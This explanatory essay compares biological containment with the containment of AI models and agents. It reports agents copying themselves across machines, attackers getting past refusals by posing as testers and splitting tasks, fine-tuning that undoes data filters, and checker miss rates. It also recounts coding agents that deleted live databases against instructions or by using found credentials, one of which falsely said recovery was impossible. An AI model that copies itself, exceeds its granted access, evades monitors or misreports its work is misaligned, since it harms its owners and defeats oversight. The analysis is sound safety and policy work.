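An agent could make 17 attempts quickly if nobody interfered. Another model completed a chain of three copies, using machines on three continents, in under three hours. But most real targets would be harder, and the owner of an expensive server would probably notice that a large model was using it.

Cheap devices attract less attention, but they are very slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) a second, so a 1,000-token answer would take about 43 minutes. They expected the number of copies on such devices to take days to double. If it took three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month, while bacteria that divide every hour would reach that number in ten hours.

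These tests examined whether agents could copy themselves, and they provide much less evidence about how long the copies would last. Air and colleagues stopped their chain after the third copy. Some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. This matters for open-weight releases because a self-copying agent can keep downloading a model while it is public, and cleaning an infected machine does not remove that source.

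### How long does holding a model back help?

A company can keep its own weights private, but it cannot stop another company from publishing an equally capable model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the delay between the day a closed model with a given score first became publicly available and the day an open-weight model with the same score came out. The delay was 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and it had grown to 93 by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out in the 29 days since its release. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

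Other estimates of the lag are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the lag on its own index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which argues for openness, estimated a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

The lag also depends on the skill. For hacking, AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, likewise judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

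Some of the shorter estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones. Some of the public questions may have been in the models' training data, which would inflate their scores.

Holding back a model's weights therefore seems to delay the spread of its abilities by two to ten months. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, from two closed models. If open-weight models were four to seven months behind, they would reach that level between August and November. Those months can be valuable, but only if software companies and hospitals use them to repair their systems. Developers may get a longer warning because, as Raschka notes, their private models may reach a given score before the public sees a model that does.

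### The case for publishing weights

Keeping a model's weights secret also limits independent scrutiny. Outside researchers can examine an open-weight model directly and may find faults the developer missed, although Bengio and colleagues caution that nobody can guarantee they will. Researchers can also test a hosted model, but only as much as the provider allows.

Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic, Papadatos, called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Both could be right, since Hugging Face has far more people able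 to use such a tool than most hospitals do. Having their own copy of a model also lets defenders study an attack without sending sensitive data to another company.

Access matters most to people large developers have little reason to serve. Adapting a published model costs far less than training a leading one. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose disease in cassava leaves where there is no signal.

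Mozilla also worries that if a few companies host all the best models, they will have the power to set the price, decide who may use them and withdraw them at will. OpenAI's quick rollback in 2025 was good for its users, but the same power would let a company remove a model that a hospital depends on. The hospital can keep an open-weight model for as long as it likes because nobody can recall it. Open weights spread this power only partly, since a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs a rack of costly chips, and few organisations can afford to train a rival.

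These are good reasons to publish most models, including the speech and cassava models, which pose little obvious danger, but they are weaker reasons to publish a model that could do serious harm. Advocates often reply that one more release changes little if a similar model is already public. Bengio and colleagues use the term "marginal risk" for the risk a release adds to what existing technology already poses. They think it is sensible to estimate this but warn that small increases add up. If each of ten releases raised the total risk by 5%, which might look acceptable each time, the total would rise by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), and none of the ten developers could take its model back.

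## Can containment prevent deliberate misuse?

The air locks and weakened bacteria of the 1970s guarded against accidents. Biologists call this biosafety, and they call guarding against theft and deliberate misuse biosecurity. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), biosecurity is mainly about people who make, obtain or release a harmful organism on purpose or without permission.

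A barrier that works against accidents may be useless against people who intend harm. A filter traps stray droplets, but it doesn't stop a researcher from leaving with a vial in a coat pocket. In the autumn of 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American journalists and senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died before prosecutors could charge him, and a panel of scientists later judged the laboratory evidence inconclusive. If the FBI was right, better safety cabinets would not have prevented the attacks, because growing the spores was part of Ivins's job.

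Biosecurity therefore depends on knowing who is inside the laboratory. In the United States, the FBI now checks the background of everyone who handles the most dangerous pathogens, which is manageable because they number only in the thousands. A hosted AI model can have hundreds of millions of users, and the provider may know little more about most of them than an email address. The provider lets them all past the barrier because that is how it makes money. Even if almost none of them mean harm, the few who do could outnumber the combined staff of the country's high-containment laboratories.

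### Evidence of misuse

The clearest current evidence concerns hacking. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security testers wrote the first of these tools to find gaps in their own clients' defences. One tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

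The NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the frameworks, combined with either "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". An API lets other software use a hosted model, and these resellers sell that access without the provider's permission. Attackers could therefore run an open-weight model without anyone's permission, or conceal their identity by using a hosted model through somebody else's account.

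These attackers did not need an unusually powerful model. According to the NCSC, they exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. The frameworks worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run. They were also noisy and easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. If this account is right, keeping the best models from the public would have prevented few of the autumn's attacks. It might still prevent worse attacks that cheap models cannot yet carry out.

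The evidence on biological weapons is harder to interpret, and it comes from experiments rather than attacks. Chan and colleagues review several studies that compared people using AI with people who had only the internet. In an early test with 100 participants, OpenAI found at most a mild benefit from GPT-4, too small to be statistically significant. A later randomised study gave 153 novices laboratory tasks related to working with viruses. Those using AI models from mid-2025 were not significantly more successful, although they got slightly further with some steps. But in a 2026 study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it.

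In these studies, AI appears to help much more with finding and analysing information than with laboratory work. Some researchers think the studies understate the risk, because newer models can guide a user through practical steps that once required experience. Chan and colleagues found no published case of anyone using AI to design a new human pathogen and then showing in the laboratory that it worked.

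### Controlling who can use a model

Access control is the closest equivalent to physical containment. The model remains as capable as before, and safety depends on the barriers around it, such as identity checks, refusals to answer certain questions, and monitoring for abuse.

Anthropic combined these in June 2026, when it launched two versions of the same model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), anyone could use Fable 5, but safeguards passed questions on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. The company kept this division in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos through verification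 programmes. Andrew Lewis had wanted to vet the recipients of his virus hybrids in a similar way.

The scale of a hosted model explains why the public version quietly switches to a weaker model. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average and sometimes caught harmless requests. Suppose that people start 10 million sessions in a day, that 100 of these involve a serious attempt to do harm, and that the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions:

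10,000,000 × 0.04 = 400,000 alarms

Even if the safeguards catch all 100 attempts, only one alarm in 4,000 is genuine. No company's staff could investigate that many alarms, and banning everyone who set one off would punish many students and programmers. Answering flagged requests with a weaker model would inconvenience innocent users only slightly. It would also give attackers less help, provided that the weaker model could not do what they asked, but it often could for the familiar kinds of attack that the NCSC described.

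An attacker can also make a harmful job look innocent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be working for the Chinese state, using its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. The hackers had told the model they were testing a client's defences, and had divided the work into small pieces that each seemed harmless. The model's refusals did not stop them. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the attacks, but a few of the break-ins had already succeeded.

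Checking identities helps, because a vetted organisation has a reputation to lose. But vetting a hospital or a security company doesn't vet everyone who works there. Chan and colleagues describe insiders as a distinct risk because they can get round verification, authorisation and monitoring, which makes safeguards on the model less effective. Ivins would presumably have passed an identity check. The resellers raise a similar problem, since the person the provider checked may not be the person who uses the account.

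Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, so Fable is more like a dangerous strain in a good safety cabinet than a weakened bacterium. A thief who stole the weights would get the model without the separate systems that screen its users' questions.

Access controls are hard to test as rigorously as Asilomar demanded. A company can pay skilled people to try to get past them, but it has to keep doing so, because attackers learn from one another and may find new methods. The 5% figure measures how often the safeguards interrupt people, nearly all of them innocent, not how often a determined attacker succeeds.

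### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Biological containment relied on organisms that could not survive outside the laboratory. An AI developer can try something similar by building a model that lacks a dangerous ability. This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers cannot check or monitor users.

Most safety training comes too late to prevent deliberate misuse. The developer first trains the model on an enormous collection of text and then trains it to refuse certain requests. Much of the knowledge needed to answer those requests stays in the weights. Somebody who has the weights can usually recover that knowledge by fine-tuning the model for a few hundred steps or fewer, each a small adjustment of the weights.

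In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried removing biology that somebody might use to make a weapon from a model's training data before training began. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the documents contained too few of these terms to cause concern and stayed in the training data. A small AI classifier scored the rest, and the researchers discarded those above a threshold. In the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and discarded everything the blocklist had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The blocklist and classifier together needed less than 1% as much computing as the training.

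O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on either filtered or unfiltered text. They then tested the models with questions about harmless biology, as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The standard test offers four answers to each question, so guessing should score 25%, but always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the four options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and filtering did not measurably reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

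The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter was meant to remove. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed after less than a tenth as much training. Circuit breaking, a rival method, disrupts a model's processing of harmful subjects after the model has learned them. Its effect wore off quickly even when the researchers fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, much as a business might innocently fine-tune a model on its own documents.

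This safeguard has come closer than the other AI safeguards described here to the kind of testing that NIH demanded of weakened bacteria. O'Brien and colleagues compared models with and without it, published their methods and deliberately tried to restore the missing ability. Knowledge that was never in the weights is hard to restore with one small change, as were the stretches of DNA that Roy Curtiss deleted from chi-1776.

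But the attack was small. It took about 17 hours on two AI chips. If each chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the bill is:

17 hours × 2 chips × $3 ≈ $100

The attackers also used only about one token for every 1,800 the model was trained on. Resisting $100 worth of tampering is a big improvement on earlier methods, but a criminal group could spend a thousand times as much, and a government far more. The models were also small, even by 2025 standards, and a larger model might infer some of the missing knowledge from what remained.

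Supplying the missing information in the prompt was also a much easier way round the filter. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions whose answers appeared in the summaries of published biology papers. When they included the relevant summary with each question, the filtered models answered well. An agent with a search tool can look up such information itself. Circuit breaking helped because it also interfered with the model's use of supplied text, so the two methods worked better together. Even together, they did not withstand fine-tuning and supplied text at once.

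O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so a model that depends on such papers may not add much danger. This is reassuring for simple facts, but less so if the hard part is combining facts from many papers, which the test did not measure. Chi-1776 depended on a substance that an escaped cell would not find in nature, whereas much of what a filtered model lacks is available in a university library.

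### Controlling the data

A similar safeguard on a biological model proved weaker. Evo 2 is an AI model trained on DNA sequences from across the living world. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, so the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. Another group then fine-tuned it on sequences from 110 such viruses. Chan and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model gained a modest ability to identify variants of the Covid virus that can evade immunity, and conclude that filtering the training data is not enough on its own.

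Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), some of whom took part in the fine-tuning study, draw a further conclusion from it in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*. If a model needs particular data to acquire a dangerous ability, controlling that data could keep the ability from coming back. At the meeting that marked Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, more than 100 researchers endorsed controls on data. Bloomfield and colleagues propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data.

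| Level | What an AI model could learn from the data |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nothing of special concern; this covers the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or escape detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment |
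| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous than the natural forms |

The BDL name alludes to laboratory biosafety levels, but the numbers do not correspond, so BDL-3 data need not come from a level 3 laboratory. Anyone could use BDL-0 data freely. The controls would become stricter with each level and could include physical security keys, records of who has used the data, download limits, and decoy files that raise an alarm when opened.

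For especially sensitive data, the researchers propose trusted research environments. A scientist sends a program to run on a secure computer that holds the data, and only results that pass a check come out. OpenSAFELY, in England, already does this with health records. If a scientist trained an AI model on the most hazardous data, the model's weights would also have to stay inside. Such an environment is much like a laboratory with an air lock, except that it contains information. Running one for AI would be harder than for medical statistics, because training a large model takes far more computing power than most of these environments have.

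The scheme has a large gap because it covers only new data. Scientists have already published a great deal about viruses, and nobody can withdraw it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the most worrying abilities to depend on data from experiments that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, and much of that data does not exist yet. They admit that this is an assumption. Some models already use a virus's genetic sequence alone to predict how well it will thrive. If such models become good enough, restricting the experimental data will achieve much less.

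The BDLs are still an untested design by the standard of 1975. Bloomfield and colleagues call them a set of hypotheses and want researchers to measure how adding or removing each type of data changes what a model can do. The Evo 2 results begin to provide that evidence. Restricting data could also make open-weight models safer, because attackers would find it harder to restore a filtered model's capabilities without the missing data. But slowing the spread of information during an epidemic could lead to deaths, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak.

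### How much hacking skill did Moonshot remove?

Moonshot applied filtering to a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and to a skill rather than a body of facts. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily with more training, although nobody had intended this. Moonshot traced the ability to security material in the general training data and to security tasks among the model's practice exercises. The company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

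The company then tested the result on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. For each flaw, the model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had to gain the power to run commands of its own choosing. It had three attempts. Constantin gives the scores of four models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
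|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

Without the cuts, the new model would have gained 57.2 percentage points on its predecessor. The cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. They doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but that would hardly hinder an attacker with a list of targets. The comparison with weakened bacteria is loose, but a strain that had lost only a tenth of its ability to survive would have been far above the EK2 survival limit of one in 100 million.

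The effect is small partly because hacking overlaps heavily with programming. A model that understands code well enough to repair a flaw has most of the knowledge it needs to exploit one, whereas a model can be very good at history or mathematics without knowing anything about viruses. Another reason may be that Moonshot AI built K3.1 Pro by training K3 further. Moonshot could not remove what K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues trained from scratch.

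K3 may be weak at hacking because Anthropic restricts what its model Claude will answer. In preliminary results from a small set of tests by NIST, the US standards agency, K3 was far worse at writing exploits than leading American models with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 largely on Claude's answers, as the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused it of doing. Anthropic blocks advanced questions about attacking computers, so those answers would have contained little about hacking. If K3 was trained this way, Anthropic's access controls accidentally filtered a competitor's training data. The protection was temporary, because Moonshot's next round of training more than made up for it.

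Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid publishing weights that would advance "the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The company said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. The cuts to its hacking ability also moved it from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, so they may have kept Moonshot from giving attackers the best free hacking model available.

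Moonshot's rule is a much weaker requirement than the one in 1975. Berg and colleagues wanted an organism that could not survive outside the laboratory, no matter how many hardier organisms were already out there. Under Moonshot's rule, the permitted level of danger rises every time a competitor releases a stronger model. The rule also treats equally capable closed and open models as equally dangerous, although the provider of a closed model can monitor its users and cut them off.

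Maier rightly credits Moonshot with publishing a comparison with and without the cuts, which other developers could copy. But the company designed the test, ran it and decided what result was good enough. Curtiss also helped judge his own strain, but he had to persuade the rest of NIH's committee. Moonshot's scores also apply only to the model as released. Anyone can fine-tune it on the security material that Moonshot left out, much of which is public, and a test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would measure how quickly fine-tuning restores the lost 9.5 points.

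### Defenders need the same skills

Chi-1776 was engineered so that it could not live outside the laboratory, but it could still copy DNA, which was what researchers wanted it for. With hacking, however, the dangerous ability and the useful one are nearly the same. To help repair a hospital's software, a model must be able to find its flaws, which an attacker also needs to do.

Moonshot defends releasing its weights by arguing that open models let more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get attention. There is good evidence that AI helps with repairs. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, who said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in the previous month, and that AI was enabling people to find and fix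 flaws "faster than ever".

However, a repair helps only after people install it, and attackers can exploit the flaw until then. Martin reported that David Chismon, one of the NCSC's technology chiefs, thought AI would probably help attackers more than defenders for now, because nobody could yet rely on it to run defences without supervision. That is a reason to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does with Mythos. But Anthropic then has to decide who counts as a defender, and a small charity with an old server may never apply.

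Governments also have trouble separating defensive tools from offensive ones. AsiaOne reported that China's draft export controls of October 2026 would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware but only restrict exports of tools for discovering flaws. The distinction is reasonable in principle because companies have good reasons to search for flaws and few to write malware, but finding a flaw is often the hardest part of an attack.

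In biology it may be easier to prevent misuse while still helping legitimate researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could filter out dangerous knowledge during training, then give trusted users a separate database that the model can consult. Filtered models readily use text they are given, which would be an advantage here. A vaccine researcher could use the model with the database, while the public, or a thief who stole only the weights, would have just the filtered model. This arrangement combines both parts of 1970s containment, a weakened host and controlled access. It would probably work less well for hacking, because a database can supply facts more easily than skill.

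### Checking DNA orders

A person who wants to use AI to make a virus eventually needs physical material, often DNA. Many laboratories order DNA from companies that make it to order. These companies can compare the requested sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check who is ordering it. Chan and colleagues call synthesis "a critical control point", because it is where a design on a computer becomes a molecule that living cells can copy.

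Screening has a big advantage over safeguards on the model because it works the same way whether the customer used a hosted model, a stolen one, an open-weight one or a textbook. The screener also doesn't have to guess anyone's intentions from a conversation, since the sequence itself is evidence.

AI could make the check less reliable. Screening systems have often looked for similarity to known hazardous sequences, but AI can design a protein that does the same job as a natural one with a very different sequence. Chan and colleagues cite a set of tests that included evading DNA screening, in which every AI agent did better than the median human expert. Benchtop machines that make DNA also weaken the check, because a researcher who owns one may not need to place an order. Screeners will have to predict what a sequence does as well as check what it resembles, and extend screening to these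 machines.

Screening DNA orders is containment only in the sense that it tries to keep a dangerous organism from being made in the wrong laboratory. The scientists of 1975 put their barriers around something that already existed in a laboratory. Screening does not contain the AI model, which may be on thousands of computers by then, or the information the model has provided. The scientists' method of multiplying each barrier's chance of failure can still be applied to the steps from a design to DNA to a working organism, but only if the barriers are independent. They are not independent if the model that supplied the design can also help disguise the order.

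Hacking has no equivalent of the DNA company, because an attack consists entirely of information and requires no rare material that a supplier could refuse to sell. The main protection outside the model is to repair the targets, and the NCSC said that good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. A repaired server is protected even if every copy of the model remains in circulation, so this defence is more like vaccinating a population than locking a laboratory.

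## Does containment work for AI agents that must act in the world to be useful?

Biologists could keep their bacteria in the laboratory and still publish what they learned, but an AI agent that books flights needs access to the airline's website and eventually to a payment card. In a sealed sandbox, it could at most list flights from information it already had. The access that makes an agent useful also lets it do damage, so a provider can't make it safe just by isolating it more strictly.

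### What people let their agents reach

Two products brought this problem to consumers in autumn 2026. Meta launched a personal agent called Muse on 8 September, and OpenAI launched agents called Dots three weeks later. Both run on computers in the provider's cloud and keep working after the user closes the app.

OpenAI's Dots can watch apartment listings for weeks, search a connected inbox and, with permission, fill in saved website logins (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). American subscribers can also have a Dot check out at online shops, though they still approve every purchase. Meta (2026) said at the launch that Muse can fill in forms, send email and negotiate on its owner's behalf. Forkast lists payments, health data and smart home devices among the things Muse can access.

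More than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in the first month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said about a quarter of the people who had created a Muse were using it every day (Syzov, *Muse AI already has more than 10 million users*, 2026). That is roughly 2.5 million daily users. Companies are handing over access too. Dots are on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

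### How an authorised agent does harm

An agent with permission to act can cause harm without escaping or breaking in. Typically, its instructions leave something out and it guesses. Its broad permissions let it act on the guess, the action is hard to reverse, and the owner finds out too late to step in.

The harm can be trivial. In February 2025, the columnist Geoffrey Fowler was using Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, to look for cheap eggs when it spent $31 on a dozen, according to AARP. Coding agents have done more damage because their owners give them access to whole businesses.

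In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes without explicit permission. On the ninth day he found that it had deleted his live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, Tom's Hardware reported. The agent told him that he could not restore an earlier version. Lemkin tried anyway and it worked, according to his posts reproduced by LatestLY. Replit offered him a refund and announced that it would separate development databases from live ones and improve its tools for restoring data, SFist (2025) reported.

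Lemkin's instruction was unambiguous, but it was only a request to the model, like a sign on an unlocked laboratory door. The agent still had the power to change the database.

PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, had taken more care. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. According to Botcrawl, the agent's login details didn't match, so it searched the company's code for a workaround. In an unrelated file it found a token, a kind of digital key, for the cloud provider Railway. The token gave much wider access than PocketOS had realised, and the agent used it to delete a storage volume that turned out to hold the live data. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent had guessed and skipped verification.

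The deletion took nine seconds. The same command destroyed that volume's backups, and PocketOS was offline for 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Railway's chief executive later helped recover the data, according to ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026). PocketOS had, in a sense, kept the agent away from its live system, but it had left a key to that system where the agent could find it.

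### What replaces the wall

Developers try to interrupt this sequence at several points, starting with the agent's permissions. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a Muse user can let it read something without letting it make changes, and can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Muse can also use a stored password without seeing it, so it can't take the password elsewhere. If PocketOS's token had worked only in staging, the agent's guess would have done very little damage.

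Permissions are more dangerous in combination. Meta's engineers proposed the Agents Rule of Two, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties: it reads material from untrusted sources, it can see private data, and it can change things or send messages. An agent with all three could follow instructions hidden in a stranger's email and send away its owner's bank statements. A good personal assistant needs all three because its job is to read strangers' emails, know its owner's affairs and reply, so under the rule a person has to supervise it.

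Supervision usually means approval before an action that is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* counts sending a message, deleting a file, changing security settings and buying something among the actions that may need extra review. For accounts connected to ChatGPT, users may see up to four settings:

| Setting | What ChatGPT can do without asking |
|---|---|
| Always ask | Nothing |
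| Allow read actions | Read information |
| Allow low-risk actions | Read information and make changes that OpenAI's system rates as low-risk |
| Allow all actions | Anything the connected app supports |

Both companies also put a second system between the agent and the world. In Muse, this is a separate agent called Sentinel, which can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. It resembles a laboratory safety cabinet with a door that opens for some things, and its value depends on how well it judges which actions to let through.

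A spending limit is cruder and in some ways better. If an agent's card has $100 on it, the agent can't lose more than $100, whether it misunderstood its owner, fell for a fake shop or chose badly. The limit works without anyone having to predict the agent's behaviour, which makes it the closest thing an agent has to physical containment. But limits also restrict sales. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* that demand was so high that Zuckerberg had to get the payments company Stripe to raise credit limits. Those limits may not have been meant to contain the agent, but a safety limit would come under the same pressure to be raised.

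Logs and undo help after a mistake has happened. Muse keeps a record of everything it has done and plans to do, and a Dot's profile lists its finished and current tasks. A log helps the owner notice a mistake sooner, if the owner reads it. Undo can make the mistake almost harmless, as it did for Lemkin, but the agent must not be able to destroy the means of undoing it. PocketOS lost its backups along with its database because one command could reach both. Undo doesn't really work for an email once the recipient has read it.

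### Do these safeguards work?

The evidence is patchy, and it covers how often people use the safeguards better than how much harm they prevent.

Approval is the best studied safeguard and may be the weakest. Techlicious reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission requests, a pattern Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". This doesn't by itself prove carelessness, because most of the requests were probably fine. A better test would slip in some harmful requests and count how many people approved them. Still, someone who has clicked "allow" 50 times in a morning is unlikely to study the next request closely. Axios reported that Meta's executives had the same worry and let Muse carry out previously authorised, lower-risk tasks without asking again.

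A second AI system can check an agent's actions without getting tired, but it also makes mistakes. In March 2026 Anthropic's engineers described a checker that decides which of Claude Code's actions can go ahead without a prompt. They tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17% of them, or about nine. It also mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The checker is much better than no check, but it falls far short of the standard NIH set for a weakened bacterium.

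Anthropic had published broader figures a month earlier, from about a million actions that its customers' agents took through its API. About 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73%, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude itself made these judgements from limited context, so they are rough. They also leave a fifth of the actions with no visible safeguard. If Muse's daily users each had it take 20 actions a day, and the same 0.8% were irreversible, the total would be:

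2,500,000 × 20 × 0.008 = 400,000 irreversible actions a day

Meta couldn't have staff review that many, so the reviewing falls to the users and to Sentinel.

Many developers publish little about the safety of their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about outside testing for 23. For a few, it found no documented way to stop the agent once it was running. Some of these developers may have good safeguards that they don't describe, but customers can't tell. Even the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, describes security as striving to keep pace with the agents in its *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), which ends with a list of unsolved technical problems.

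### Earning more autonomy

A cautious user could also use the four ChatGPT settings to build trust gradually, beginning with "always ask", letting the agent read freely once it has done well for a few weeks, and later letting it make small changes. OpenAI released Dots in stages too, first to subscribers paying $100 a month, then to a few on the $20 plan in November, and to everyone on that plan on 2 December. This looks a lot like the EU's step-by-step principle for engineered crops.

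Unlike a crop developer, however, who needs a public authority's consent for each trial, OpenAI decided for itself when to move on, partly on the basis of cost. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, reported that the company had used the first stage to make Dots more reliable, but that wider release had also depended on making them cheaper to run.

A clean record also proves less than it seems to. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 3% of tasks. The chance that it completes 100 tasks without one is:

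0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

A user who has seen 100 good results can be fairly confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 tasks without a failure, far more than most people will ever give an agent. Providers can pool the records of millions of users, which is an advantage over the field trials of the 1980s. But those records are evidence about a particular model, and the model can change. Forlini reported that OpenAI began routing Dots' tasks to different models in November, and OpenAI released two new models later that month. A Dot's owner may not notice such a change, whereas NIH required new data whenever a biologist changed a certified host or its vector.

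The tasks can change as well. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's "superintelligence" laboratory, had to stop an agent from deleting her inbox, according to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*. Yue explained online that the agent, OpenClaw, had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox, and that she had told it to confirm before acting. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense its record of their conversation, and the condensed version left out that instruction. She couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. The small practice inbox had misled her much as small plots of bentgrass had misled biologists.

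Experienced users seem to rely less on approving each step and more on watching. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without prompts in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching may well be the more sensible way to supervise slow work, but it wouldn't have helped PocketOS, which had only nine seconds to intervene.

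### Many agents at once

All these safeguards concern one agent and its owner. Agents also interact with other agents, and their combined behaviour can be harmful even if each one passes its tests.

A simple case comes from 2011, long before modern agents. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking over a million dollars each for a book about flies. Both evidently used pricing programs. One set its price each day at 0.9983 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because the seller didn't own the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if an order came in. Each daily round therefore multiplied the price by:

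0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.27

At that rate, a $100 book costs more than $23 million after 52 days, and the higher price actually peaked at nearly $23.7 million. Either program would have made one sensible adjustment and stopped if it had been tested alone against a competitor with a fixed price.

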